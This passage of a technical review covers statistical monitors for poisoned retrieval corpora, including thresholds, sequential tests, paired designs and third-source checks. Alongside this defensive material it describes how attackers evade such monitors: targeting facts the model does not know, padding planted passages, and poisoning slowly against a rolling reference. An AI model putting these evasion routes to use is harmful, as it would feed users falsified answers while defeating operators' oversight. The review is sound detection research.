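In the middle row, the monitor loses most of its signal because the attack has lost most of its effect, so the weaker signal matters little to the operator. The adapted attack restores both the effect and the signal.

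There are two reasons to treat the success rates with some caution. With GPT-4o on Natural Questions and a retriever alone, 88% of replies under PoisonedRAG counted as successful attacks and 33% as correct. At least a fifth therefore counted as both, perhaps because they mentioned both answers, so the success rate overstates how often the false answer replaced the true one. The adapted attack also relied on access to models similar to the victim's. When Nie and colleagues removed the part that accounted for the reranker, its success with GPT-4o fell from 92% to 56%.

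### The objection that memory is weakest where retrieval matters most

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *EcoSafeRAG* that a defence based on the model's memory contradicts the purpose of RAG, which is to fill gaps in that memory, and may introduce the model's biases. So when they compared TrustRAG with their own defence, they left out the TrustRAG stage that consults memory. Their defence examines the sentences around each candidate claim and removes claims whose surroundings resemble known poison. With Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, it reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 85% to zero without using the model's knowledge. But it depends on planted texts having a recognisable style, which future attackers may avoid.

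Bias in the model's own answers is less of a concern for a monitor than for a defence that rewrites answers, because a biased or mistaken internal answer makes the monitor less sensitive but doesn't corrupt any replies.

Missing knowledge is a more serious problem, but a broad attack can still raise the disagreement rate if it affects some questions the model can answer. Suppose the model knows the answers to 20% of the questions employees ask a company assistant. If an attacker changes half of all retrieved answers without regard to what the model knows, the rate can rise by up to h × K = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, or 100 extra contradictions per 1,000 questions, even though the other 80% of questions contribute nothing. If the attacker changes only 5% of the answers, the limit is 10 extra contradictions per 1,000 questions.

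This reply fails when the attacker mainly targets questions that the model can't answer. Someone who wants to falsify a company's payment procedures would choose such questions even without trying to avoid the monitor, and an attacker who knew about the monitor could choose them deliberately. K would then be close to zero among the attacked questions, whatever it was for the whole batch. In the company example, such an attacker could change up to 80% of the retrieved answers with almost no effect on the disagreement rate.

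## Setting the reference rate and the alarm threshold

Suppose a monitor records 165 disagreements in a batch of 500 questions. Whether that is a warning sign depends on how many disagreements a clean corpus would produce and how much the count varies by chance. An operator finds out by calibrating the monitor in seven steps:

1. Choose a snapshot of the corpus that there is good reason to trust, and freeze it.
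2. Draw a sample of questions that represents real use.
3. Run the monitor on the snapshot and measure the disagreement rate in each category of question.
4. Weight the category rates by the current mix of questions. The result is r0.
5. Decide how often a false alarm is acceptable.
6. Work out a number of disagreements that a clean batch would reach no more often than that.
7. Check this threshold on clean questions that played no part in the earlier steps.

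Nobody appears to have published such a calibration for a disagreement monitor, so the monitor's numbers in this section come from worked examples. The evidence on how thresholds fail comes from other detectors.

### Measuring the clean rate

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis on a system for UK building rules, gives an example of a trusted snapshot. It uses official documents downloaded from the government's website and lists them in a manifest with their hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone edits a file. The thesis fixed its 150 test questions before the first attack and ran every attack on an isolated copy of the index.

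A later experiment in the thesis exposed a gap in this approach. A filter withheld the text of any document missing from the manifest, but the wording of one such document still reached the model in 14 of 16 measurable cases, through descriptions the system had generated while turning the documents into a knowledge graph. A snapshot therefore has to cover the documents and everything derived from them. The safest way to get one is to rebuild the index from trusted files instead of copying the live index.

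The sample questions should come from logs of real use, because r0 depends on the mix of questions. When the mix changes, reweighting the category rates gives the right r0 only if the operator has measured every category well. With 20 calibration questions in a category whose rate is 0.60, the standard error of that rate is 0.11. If the category later grows to a fifth of traffic, it alone adds an uncertainty of 0.022 to r0, slightly more than that from a full calibration sample of 500 questions. It's therefore worth oversampling rare categories.

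### From a false alarm rate to a threshold

The acceptable false alarm rate depends on how many alarms someone has time to investigate. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) converts false alarm rates into daily alerts for detectors that check every retrieval. At a false alarm rate of 0.01%, one detector produced fewer than ten alerts a day. At 0.1%, another produced 68 to 97 a day on one corpus. A disagreement monitor makes only one decision per batch, so a much higher rate is acceptable. With one batch a day and a 1% rate, an operator can expect three or four false alarms a year.

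Take r0 = 0.30, a batch of n = 500 questions and a false alarm rate of 1%. If the questions are independent, a clean batch produces 500 × 0.30 = 150 disagreements on average, with a standard deviation of

√(n r0 (1 − r0)) = √105 = 10.2.

A normally distributed count exceeds its average by more than 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, which puts the threshold near 150 + 2.33 × 10.2 = 174. Because counts are whole numbers, the exact threshold comes from the binomial distribution, under which a clean batch reaches 174 slightly more than 1% of the time and 175 about 0.9% of the time. The monitor should therefore raise an alarm at 175 or more.

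The 165 disagreements at the start of this section would therefore not trigger the alarm. The toy batch, where the count rose from two to five, would not trigger it either. If ten questions each have a 0.2 chance of disagreement, there will be five or more disagreements about 3% of the time.

Power depends on the hit share h and the poisoned-question rate r1, which determine the batch's disagreement rate r through the mixture formula. The table assumes r1 = 0.90.

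| Hit share h | Expected disagreements in 500 | Power with 500 questions | Questions needed for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 153 | 2% | 76,000 |
| 5% | 165 | 18% | 3,100 |
| 10% | 180 | 70% | 800 |
| 20% | 210 | over 99% | 200 |

The last column comes from

n = [(2.33 √(r0(1 − r0)) + 1.28 √(r(1 − r))) / (r − r0)]²,

where 1.28 is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to 90% power. For h = 5%, r = 0.33 and the formula gives (1.669 / 0.03)² ≈ 3,100. Because the shift r − r0 is squared, an attack a fifth as large requires about 25 times as many questions.

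A batch of 500 questions works well for detecting an attack that has changed a fifth of the answers, but it is nearly useless for one that has changed a hundredth. Detecting the smaller attack would take a batch of 76,000 questions and over 150,000 model calls, not counting the judge's comparisons. A busy public assistant might be able to pay for that, but an internal help desk probably doesn't receive that many questions in a year.

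### Counting only the confident answers

The operator can make the alarm more sensitive with the same traffic by leaving out questions on which the model is guessing. Suppose repeated sampling shows that the model is confident on half of the questions. These have r0 = 0.10 and r1 = 0.95, and the other half have r0 = 0.50 and r1 = 0.85, so the averages are still 0.30 and 0.90. A batch of 500 now yields 250 usable questions, and the 1% threshold is 38 disagreements.

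| Hit share h | Power with 250 confident questions | Confident questions needed for 90% power | Questions to draw from traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 17,000 | 33,000 |
| 5% | 36% | 730 | 1,450 |
| 10% | 93% | 200 | 400 |

For a 5% hit share, power doubles even though the monitor uses only half of the batch. Questions that the model answers confidently leave more room for new contradictions, and the number of contradictions they produce with a clean knowledge base varies less from batch to batch. The saving is smaller in model calls than in questions because repeated sampling needs several calls per question.

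The monitor selects questions using only the model's own answers, so planted documents can't influence which questions it keeps. The table assumes that poison affects questions the model answers confidently as often as those it doesn't, which wouldn't hold if an attacker targeted facts the model doesn't know.

### Why clean batches raise too many alarms

The threshold of 175 assumes that r0 is exactly 0.30. In practice the operator estimates it from a clean sample of n₀ questions, and the estimate has its own error. A threshold that allows for both sources of chance is

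r0 + 2.33 √(r0(1 − r0)(1/n + 1/n₀)).

For a batch of 500, this gives a threshold of about 184 disagreements if the clean sample also had 500 questions and about 177 if it had 2,000. An operator who measured r0 on 500 questions and kept the threshold at 175 would have a false alarm rate of about 5% on average instead of 1%. An unlucky sample can make it much higher. If the true clean rate is 0.33 but the sample gave 0.30, then until someone measures the clean rate again, every clean batch has an 18% chance of raising an alarm, the same as a batch with a 5% hit share in the table above.

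Correlated questions have a similar effect. After a product launch, many users may ask nearly the same thing, and a single outdated fact can then produce several disagreements at once. Statisticians describe the loss of information by a design effect,

D = 1 + (b − 1)c,

where b is the number of questions in each group of similar ones and c is the correlation of their outcomes within a group. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.25, D = 2, so 500 questions carry only as much information as 250 independent ones. The standard deviation of the clean count rises from 10.2 to 14.5, the old threshold produces false alarms about 4.5% of the time, and restoring the 1% rate means raising it to about 184. Power against a 10% hit share then drops from 70% to about 40%.

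*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) reports that published detectors also miss their intended rates. Kumar and Sahaym ran existing filters for retrieved passages on four corpora of general, medical, financial and legal text, and counted how many clean passages each filter rejected. Earlier sections describe the filters in the table, except for DRS and this version of RAGuard. DRS looks for passages with unusual embedding vectors. This RAGuard comes from *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) and shares only its name with the one already described.

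| Filter | Intended false alarm rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1% | 0.3% |
| DRS | 1% | 10.3% |
| RAGuard (Cheng and colleagues) | 10% | 9.8% |
| TrustRAG, clustering only | none stated | 24.4% |
| ReliabilityRAG, contradiction test | none stated | 42.0% |

RAGuard compares each passage with four cutoffs, each of which lets 2.5% of ordinary texts fail, and these add up to its 10% allowance. Similarly, a disagreement monitor that tests ten topics separately, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, has up to a 10% chance of a false alarm per batch.

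DRS missed its target by different amounts on different corpora, rejecting 3.5% of clean medical passages and 15.4% of clean general ones, even though Kumar and Sahaym calibrated it separately on each corpus. In an earlier draft, they fitted it to only 199 clean passages, fewer than the 384 numbers in each embedding vector, and it rejected 94.5% of the clean medical passages. A disagreement monitor needs far less clean data because it estimates only one rate per category. Still, 12 of the 21 published defence evaluations they surveyed reported no false alarm rate at the threshold in use, so operators usually can't look up how often a borrowed threshold will raise false alarms.

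### Checking the threshold on fresh clean questions

Testing a threshold on the data used to set it makes it look better than it is. Giri and colleagues set their evaluation agent's cutoff at the tenth percentile of the trust scores in one clean sample, which accepts about 10% false alarms by design, and then tested it on different clean and poisoned cases.

*MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) describes a detector for false entries in an AI agent's memory. The detector compares each new entry with recent queries and rejects the entry if the similarity is more than two standard deviations above the average for harmless entries. Gowda set this cutoff from 50 harmless entries and then tested it in 20 trials of 1,000 entries each. The measured false alarm rate was zero, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.4%. That is the interval for a single set of 1,000 entries with no false alarms. For 20,000 independent entries,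 the upper limit would be about 0.02%, so Gowda apparently counted the 20 trials as repetitions rather than additional evidence.

The result also depended on the encoder. With the threshold at two standard deviations, five of the six encoders Gowda tried produced no false alarms, but the sixth led to between 8.6% and 13.8% of harmless entries being rejected. Raising the threshold to 2.5 removed these false alarms but lowered detection of one of the attacks from 80% to 60%. A disagreement monitor would similarly need a new check after any change to the retriever, the model or the judge.

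Checking a batch monitor's false alarm rate directly takes many questions because each batch yields only one result. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, an operator would need 299 clean batches in a row without an alarm, or about 150,000 questions. Running 20 clean batches is more realistic. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of two or more alarms among them is less than 2%, so two alarms are a good reason to distrust the threshold.

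The spread of the 20 counts is even more useful than the number of alarms. With r0 = 0.30, their standard deviation should be about 10.2. If it is 15, the design effect is about (15/10.2)² ≈ 2.2, and the operator can raise the threshold accordingly without knowing why the questions are correlated. The batches should come from different days, since shuffling one day's questions into 20 batches would hide any variation between days.

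### Testing batch after batch

With a 1% false alarm rate per batch, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 independent clean batches is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. The operator could keep that chance to about 1% by allowing a 0.01% rate per batch, but this would raise the threshold from 175 to 190 and cut the power to detect a 10% hit share from 70% to 19%.

Testing after every new observation is worse. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, studied how to monitor language models that grade other AI systems. According to Li, the usual practice is to repeat an ordinary significance test at the 5% level over a moving window whenever a new score arrives. This raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. When Li introduced a change, 16 of 60 detections came before it. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) explains that a conventional test's guarantee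 holds only if the sample size is fixed in advance, which it isn't if someone stops as soon as the result looks significant.

Sequential methods allow for repeated looks and also accumulate evidence from batch to batch. One of the oldest is CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), which comes from E. S. Page's work in 1954. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) cites that work in treating the monitoring of language models as a search for the point at which a stream of data changes. CUSUM keeps a running total

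Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 157.5),

where xₜ is the number of disagreements in batch t. The value 157.5 lies halfway between the 150 expected from a clean batch and the 165 expected with a 5% hit share. A clean batch therefore pulls the total down by 7.5 on average, and a poisoned batch pushes it up by 7.5. With an alarm level of 22, clean data cause a false alarm about once in 110 batches, roughly as often as the single-batch threshold of 175. The counts below are invented.

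| Batch | Disagreements | Difference from 157.5 | Running total S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | −5.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 163 | +5.5 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 168 | +10.5 | 16 |
| 4 | 161 | +3.5 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 171 | +13.5 | 33 (alarm) |

No single batch reaches 175, but four moderately high ones in a row are enough to trigger a CUSUM alarm. With a 5% hit share, CUSUM raises an alarm after about 3.5 batches on average, compared with 5.5 for the single-batch rule.

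CUSUM still produces false alarms at a steady rate for as long as it runs. Tests based on e-values can limit the chance of ever raising one. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 when nothing is wrong. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) monitors models in use by multiplying e-values together as data arrive and raising an alarm when the product reaches 1/α. By Ville's inequality, the chance of a false alarm is at most α, however long monitoring lasts and however often anyone checks.

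The disagreement monitor starts with a product of 1 and multiplies it by 0.33/0.30 = 1.10 for each disagreement and by 0.67/0.70 = 0.957 for each agreement. On a clean corpus the average factor is 0.30 × 1.10 + 0.70 × 0.957 = 1, as required. With α = 1%, the alarm level is 100. If 5% of the answers have changed, so that r = 0.33, the product grows by about 0.21% per question and reaches 100 after roughly 2,200 questions on average.

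That figure assumes the attack is already under way when the test begins. During clean periods the e-value product shrinks, typically to around one billionth after 10,000 clean questions. An attack that started then would take about 12,000 questions to detect instead of 2,200. CUSUM avoids this by never letting its total fall below zero. An operator can restart the e-value product regularly, but each restart brings a new 1% chance of a false alarm.

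E-values can also be averaged across topics, which matters when an attack affects only one. The average is itself a valid e-value, even if the individual e-values depend on each other. With ten topics, one e-value of 1,000 is enough to bring the average to 100. In Li's experiments, a test that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline in one of them, whereas separate tests for each topic did.

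*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses e-values to predict whether an AI agent's attempt at a task will fail, rather than to monitor a corpus. Another model scores each step the agent takes, and the method tracks the ratio of the scores' likelihood in failed attempts to their likelihood in successful ones. Because this ratio had to be estimated from data, a threshold of 1/α no longer guaranteed the false alarm rate. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues instead recorded the highest ratio reached in each successful calibration run and set the threshold above most of these peaks. The guarantee then holds with probability 1 − δ over the choice of calibration runs. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes this guarantee as weaker, but reports that the approach can catch more failures in practice.

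On questions from HotpotQA, with false alarms allowed on up to 40% of successful attempts, E-valuator caught 78% of the failures and raised false alarms on 31% of the successes. Applying the cutoff directly to the step scores caught 84% of the failures but raised false alarms on 60% of the successes. Both false alarm rates are far too high for a corpus monitor. To have any power, the method needs at least log δ / log(1 − α) successful calibration runs, which is 765 for a total false alarm rate of 1%, divided as Sadhuka and colleagues divide it (α = 0.9%, δ = 0.1%). No operator has that many runs for a corpus monitor, where each run would be an entire series of clean batches. An operator therefore has to rely on a statistical model, such as independent questions with a known r0, being approximately right.

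In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) attached a test built on Ville's inequality to a system that corrected forecasts of quantities such as electricity use and road traffic. All 135 runs on uncontaminated data raised an alarm, when only about 7 should have at α = 5% if the test's assumptions had held. On artificial independent scores, the same program raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. Replacing the test with a CUSUM version based on e-values didn't help, because it made the same assumptions about the data.

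Part of the trouble was that the alarms changed how the forecasting system learned, which altered the scores later fed to the test. A disagreement monitor avoids that loop because it changes neither the model nor the corpus. But real questions depend on one another, and no sequential test protects against a wrong reference rate. If the true clean rate were 0.33 instead of 0.30, the e-value product above would reach 100 after about 2,200 questions on a clean corpus. The operator should use a cautious upper estimate of r0 and, as Han and Qu recommend, run the finished monitor on clean data for as long as it will run in use.

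### Asking both corpora the same questions

Much of the noise in these tests comes from comparing one set of questions with another. A paired design removes this noise by running the same questions against the frozen snapshot and the live corpus. The model answers each question from memory once, and the monitor compares that answer with both retrieved answers, so the model's own errors are the same on both sides.

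Here is an invented result for 500 questions in which poison has changed 5% of the live corpus's answers.

| | Live corpus agrees with the model | Live corpus disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot agrees with the model | 328 | 22 |
| Snapshot disagrees | 7 | 143 |

The live corpus produces 22 + 143 = 165 disagreements, which would not reach the threshold of 175. McNemar's test looks only at the 29 questions on which the outcome changed. If the corpus had not moved towards or away from the model's answers, changes in the two directions would be equally likely, like heads and tails. The chance of at least 22 heads in 29 tosses is 0.4%, so at the 1% level this is an alarm. (The thesis on building rules contains a real example of the opposite result. Comparing edits that loosened a rule with edits that tightened it, it found ten discordant pairs in each direction, which is no evidence of a difference.)

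In this example, six questions change in each direction for harmless reasons, such as unstable answers from the model that reads the passages. Poison causes the other 16 new disagreements and the one other new agreement. Under these assumptions, a paired batch of 500 detects a 5% hit share roughly 60% of the time, compared with 18% for the unpaired version. The advantage shrinks as harmless changes become more common, so it helps to keep the retrieval settings fixed and the model's sampling randomness low.

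The same data allow a direct comparison of the two retrieved answers, without the model's memory. This would reveal changes even among the 143 questions on which both corpora contradict the model, including facts the model never knew, but it would also count every legitimate update. McNemar's test is less affected by updates on questions the model already gets wrong, but genuine news that contradicts a once-correct memory looks the same as poison. Sixteen important updates could produce exactly the same table without any attack. A paired alarm shows that the corpus contradicts the model more often than it did at the snapshot, and the operator still has to find out why.

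### When the attack differs from the test

Clean data determine the false alarm rate, but power also depends on the attack. Kumar and Sahaym trained a detector to recognise poisoned passages, and on medical questions it initially caught every one. When they padded the poisoned passages with shuffled words to the length of ordinary documents, the detector still usually ranked them above clean ones (AUROC 0.953), but it missed 98.6% of them at its existing threshold. A threshold that allowed 5% false alarms would have missed only 32.1%.

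The detector had learned that short passages tend to be poisoned, so the padding pushed nearly all the scores below the cutoff. When Kumar and Sahaym removed document length from its inputs, it missed only 2.6%. Resetting the threshold from clean scores helped much less in a similar test that used ordinary prose as padding. Misses fell from 98.3% to 75.0%, and false alarms rose by about 1.5 percentage points.

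A disagreement monitor that sets its threshold from clean questions alone doesn't have this exact weakness, because nothing an attacker writes can change what the threshold of 175 means. But its stated power depends on r1, which the operator measures with test documents. If real planted answers contradict the model on only 60% of the questions they hit, instead of 90%, a 10% hit share produces a disagreement rate of 0.33 instead of 0.36. Power then drops from 70% to 18%, and the operator sees no sign of the change. A table of power should therefore cover several values of r1, including a pessimistic one.

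### Stale and poisoned references

A reference rate also goes out of date, and the fix depends on the cause. If the operator replaces the model or the retriever, they can run the new version on the old snapshot to get a new r0. This doesn't use the live corpus, so poison there can't affect the result.

A judge's provider can update it at any time without notice. To detect such changes, Li uses an anchor set, a fixed collection of human-labelled items that the current judge rescores at regular intervals. The product being monitored can't affect these items, so a shift in their scores has to come from the judge. The method detected a change from one version of Google's Gemini to another in all 60 runs. A disagreement monitor could use the hand-labelled answer pairs from its first calibration as its anchor set.

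Legitimate changes to the corpus are harder to deal with, because the new reference has to include documents that the old one didn't. One option is to recalibrate continually on a window of recent data. Gowda analyses how long that window should be, assuming the drift is harmless. A short window gives a noisy estimate and a long one includes outdated data, and the best length is proportional to (σ/Δ)^(2/3), where σ is the noise in the scores and Δ is the drift per step.

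An attacker can exploit a rolling reference by adding poison slowly. Suppose poison reaches another 0.5% of questions each week, and the operator compares each week's batch of 500 with the average of the previous four. The disagreement rate rises by 0.003 a week, so each new batch has only about four more disagreements than expected from the reference. The weekly chance of an alarm rises from 1% to about 2%. After 40 weeks, a fifth of all answers have changed. By then, a reference frozen at the start would trigger an alarm in over 99% of batches.

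The operator can keep the original snapshot for long-term comparisons and build each new reference from it by adding only documents that someone has reviewed. If the paired test shows a large change between two successive references, the operator should recheck the documents that caused it before using the new reference.

None of this helps if the first snapshot was already poisoned. RAGuard, by Cheng and colleagues, has a similar risk because it sets its cutoffs using texts sampled at random from a database that may already be poisoned. For a filter that examines documents, the risk is small when poison is rare. PoisonedRAG's 500 planted texts made up about 0.02% of its smallest corpus, so a random sample of 200 texts would have about a 4% chance of including any of them. The risk could be larger for a disagreement monitor, because it samples questions and the same 500 texts could affect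 a large share of them.

If poison had already changed 10% of the answers at calibration, the operator would measure r0 as 0.36 and set the threshold at about 206, so the existing attack would look normal. If the attack then grew to 20% of answers, about 66% of batches would trigger an alarm, compared with more than 99% with a clean reference.

The best protection is to read some of the disagreements found during calibration. In that example, a sample of 500 questions would produce about 180 disagreements, 45 of them caused by poison. A reviewer who checked 20 disagreements at random against outside sources should find about five planted answers, with less than a 1% chance of finding none. If the hit share were only 1%, the reviewer would find at least one planted answer in 20 checks a little less than half the time.

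## Why a raised rate does not say which source is wrong

Enrique Lores became chief executive of PayPal on 1 March 2026. A model trained before then may still name Alex Chriss, so the monitor records a disagreement once the news reaches the corpus. It would record the same disagreement if the announcement were forged.

Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that changed after the models they tested had finished training. GPT-5.6 Luna correctly answered 24 of 103 questions about such facts from memory (23%). Models that could consult search results got between 86% and 95% right. When a model's own answer and the corpus disagree about recent news, the corpus is therefore usually the better source.

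True news and poisoned documents can also raise the rate by the same amount. In the familiar-subject example, a clean corpus contradicts the model on 300 of 1,000 questions, and an attack that changes 5% of the retrieved answers raises the count to 330. If true news changes 5% of the answers instead, and those answers contradict the model as often as the attacker's do, the count is also 330. A larger batch would make the operator more certain that the rate had risen, but it would not help identify the cause.

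### Prior odds and evidence

Pham and Tran's paper on knowledge conflicts, *Don't Pick a Winner*, treats the choice between the two sources as a problem in Bayesian statistics. Suppose the retrieved answer and the internal answer conflict, so that at most one of them is right. Let p_c be the share of such conflicts in which the retrieved answer is right, and p_m the share in which the internal answer is right. (The two can add up to less than 1, because sometimes both are wrong.) After some evidence E about the case at hand,

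log [P(retrieved right | E) / P(internal right | E)] = log(p_c / p_m) + log [P(E | retrieved right) / P(E | internal right)].

The first term on the right is the prior, which depends on the deployment. The second is the evidence, which helps only if E is more likely when one source is right than when the other is.

The familiar-subject example shows how much the prior can vary. The counts here assume that the corpus is correct apart from the poison. With 5% of answers changed, the corpus is right in 285 of the 330 conflicts and the model in about 35, so the odds favour the corpus by eight to one even during an attack. With half of all answers changed, the corpus is right in 150 of the 600 conflicts and the model in about 350. But if true news caused the rise to 330 conflicts, the corpus is right in all of them. An operator therefore can't work out p_c from the disagreement rate without knowing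 what caused the rise.

The size of a disagreement doesn't show which source is wrong. One common measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the probabilities a model gives to possible next words with and without the retrieved context. It is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 0.693 if they don't overlap. Swapping the two sets leaves the value unchanged, so a false passage that contradicts a correct model can produce the same divergence as a true passage that corrects a mistaken one.

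A symmetric measure could still help identify which source is right. If models were more confident in correct answers than in wrong ones, large divergences could be more common when the model was right. Pham and Tran prove that the divergence can't help if its distribution is the same whichever source is right, but whether that condition holds is an empirical question.

### What the GRACE benchmark measured

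To test it, Pham and Tran built GRACE, a benchmark that keeps each question fixed and changes only the context, which is a small set of linked Wikidata facts instead of text passages. Each question comes with four versions of the context, described in the table below.

The experiment used 675 questions and two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. When Llama was given a wrong context and its output began directly with a name, the average divergence was 0.375 on questions it could answer correctly from memory and 0.367 on questions it got wrong. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.022 to 0.037. Across all outputs, the averages were 0.345 and 0.343, and with Qwen both were 0.169.

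The divergence was a weak detector of bad context (AUROC 0.60), but it did not indicate whether the model had a better answer. However, every context in this second comparison was wrong, so it compared cases where the model was right with cases where both sources were wrong. A more direct test would compare cases where the model was right with cases where a true context corrected it.

Treating the divergence as evidence of which source is wrong can cause many wrong answers. AdaCAD, an earlier method, pushes the model's output further towards the context when the divergence is larger. On 267 questions where Llama knew the answer and the context was wrong, AdaCAD gave a wrong answer 70% of the time. With an ordinary prompt the rate was lower, at 20%, mostly because the model declined to answer. But when the context was right, AdaCAD scored higher than any other method tested on Llama.

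The table shows Qwen's scores with an ordinary prompt, with Astute RAG, which relies more on memory, and with Pham and Tran's system. A score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with abstentions counting as zero.

| Context | What it contains | Ordinary prompt | Astute RAG | Pham and Tran's system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | The facts that lead to the right answer | 70.5 | 40.1 | 64.3 |
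| Broken | The same facts with one missing | 37.3 | 24.6 | 44.1 |
| Wrong branch | False facts in place of the true ones | −63.9 | −8.4 | 17.9 |
| Competing | Both the true and the false facts | 46.5 | 30.4 | 55.0 |
| All four | | 22.6 | 21.7 | 45.3 |

The best existing method scored 29.4 overall with Qwen. With Llama, Pham and Tran's system scored 35.0 and the best existing method 27.5.

### Why a fixed rule loses in some deployments

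Let π be the deployment prior, the probability that an answer given by the context is right. A rule that ignores π, such as "follow the documents", has the average score

S(π) = π S_right + (1 − π) S_wrong,

where S_right and S_wrong are its scores on right and wrong contexts. This is a straight line in π. Using the clean and wrong-branch scores above, the lines for the ordinary prompt and Astute RAG cross at π = 0.65. The ordinary prompt is better in a deployment where more than 65% of contexts are right, and Astute RAG is better where fewer are.

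Someone who knew π could pick the best rule for each deployment. Their score would follow the highest line at every point, giving a convex curve that, almost by definition, no single rule can beat. The important finding is that none of the thirteen existing methods tested did well on both right and wrong contexts.

Pham and Tran's system tries to follow the curve by collecting evidence about the model's side separately. The model writes down what it knows as short notes, and a small trained network estimates how likely each note is to be true. The model then reports what the context supports and what its own knowledge supports. Finally, a selector estimates the probability that each candidate answer is correct and adjusts the answers that come from the context for the prior:

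new odds = old odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)].

Here π₀ = 0.25 is the prior from the selector's training. Suppose the selector gives a context answer a probability of 0.6, or odds of 1.5. If the operator believes half of contexts are right, the odds become 4.5 and the probability 0.82. If the operator believes one in ten is right, the odds fall to 0.5 and the probability to 0.33. The system gives its most probable answer if that answer's probability exceeds one half, and otherwise abstains.

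Judging by the published scores, the better evidence seems to matter more than the adjustable prior. On an even mix of clean and wrong-branch contexts, setting π to the true value of 0.5 gave scores of about 37 with Qwen and 23 with Llama, while leaving it at 0.25 would have given about 41 and 27. The system also needs a model that can answer questions on the subject accurately. Qwen got 60% of the housing law questions wrong, and the system scored 2.0 on them, compared with 11.4 for the ordinary prompt.

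A monitor's operator has reason to reconsider π after an alarm, but how far to lower it depends on the cause. Finding the cause requires evidence from outside the two conflicting sources.

### What a third source adds

Two sources alone cannot show which of them is less accurate. Suppose every question has M candidate answers, and a source with accuracy aᵢ picks one of the wrong candidates at random when it errs. Rescale its accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and perfection as 1:

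sᵢ = (M aᵢ − 1) / (M − 1).

If two sources make their errors independently, they agree on a share of questions equal to

1/M + [(M − 1)/M] sᵢ sⱼ.

The agreement rate therefore depends only on the product of the two values. With four candidates, 70% agreement could mean that the corpus is always right and the model is right 70% of the time, or the reverse, or that each is right 83% of the time.

Adding a third source gives three agreement rates, one for each pair, which are enough to solve for the three accuracies. In the worked example below, the model starts at 70% accuracy, the corpus at 85% and the third source at 92.5%. Poisoning lowers the corpus's accuracy to 70%. News that reaches the corpus and the third source but not the model lowers the model's accuracy to 59%.

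| Agreement between | Before | After poisoning | After true news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and corpus | 61% | 52% | 52% |
| Model and third source | 66% | 66% | 55% |
| Corpus and third source | 79% | 66% | 79% |

The two-source monitor records the same fall in agreement, from 61% to 52%, whichever source becomes less accurate. The third source shows which one it was, because it keeps agreeing with the one whose accuracy has not fallen.

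Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, apply this idea to groups of language models. They use a simplified form of a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, which estimates how reliable several observers are without knowing the right answers. It works as follows:

1. Start with a guess at each source's reliability, such as 0.6.
2. For each question, use those reliabilities and the sources' answers to calculate the probability that each candidate is right.
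3. Set each source's reliability to the average probability of the answers it gave.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the reliabilities stop changing.

Nine small models combined in this way answered 76.9% of 1,560 questions correctly, compared with 63.0% for a majority vote and 75.0% for the best single model. Weights based on the correct answers did no better, at 76.2%. The method can therefore learn which sources to trust from their agreements alone, at least on this mostly multiple-choice test.

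Rozza and colleagues prove that the data determine how reliable each source is if at least three sources differ from random guessing, their errors are independent given the true answer, and there are three or more candidate answers. With only two candidates, sources that are always right agree exactly as often as sources that are always wrong, whereas with more candidates, wrong answers tend to differ from one another.

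The estimate needs at least three sources, and it can still fail with three. When the method counted each model's eight sampled answers as one piece of evidence, average accuracy fell to 16% in 58 of the 84 three-model groups. The calculation had converged on a solution in which every model was usually wrong. A monitor with only one answer from each of three sources could fail the same way. One warning sign is that the verdict rarely matches the most common answer. On the data split examined, the two matched an average of 17% of the time in the failed groups and 67% in the others.

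### Why several readers of one corpus count as one source

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. In Rozza and colleagues' study, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% to 44% of the time, 10 to 12 percentage points more than independent errors would produce. Models from different families shared errors as often as models from the same family.

This problem gets far worse when models read the same corpus, as it did for the three models in TriShieldRAG. If an operator entered one model's memory and three models' corpus-based answers into the method above, the three corpus-based answers would tend to agree. The method would then rate those three models as reliable and the memory that disagreed with them as unreliable.

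Consulting more models has the opposite weakness, because their memories can all be out of date. Three models that finished training before March 2026 could all name Chriss as PayPal's chief executive and outvote a correct corpus. A useful third source has to be recent enough to include the change and come from people the attacker can't influence. Depending on the subject, that might be a company register, a separately maintained database or a phone call to the person responsible.

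*MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what clean documents can do. Five GPT-4o agents answered a question, read each other's answers and reported to an orchestrator, another GPT-4o call that made the final decision. Each agent had its own copy of the document collection. The question was which American experimental physicist won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics, and the attackers added three fabricated documents naming John Clarke to three of the copies.

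The three agents with poisoned copies answered Clarke. The two with clean copies correctly answered John Clauser and kept that answer after reading the others' reports. One of them noted that credible sources did not support the claims about Clarke. The orchestrator chose Clauser for the same reason, although Clarke would have won a vote. A single agent with the same false documents also answered Clarke. All five agents used the same model, so the difference came from the documents.

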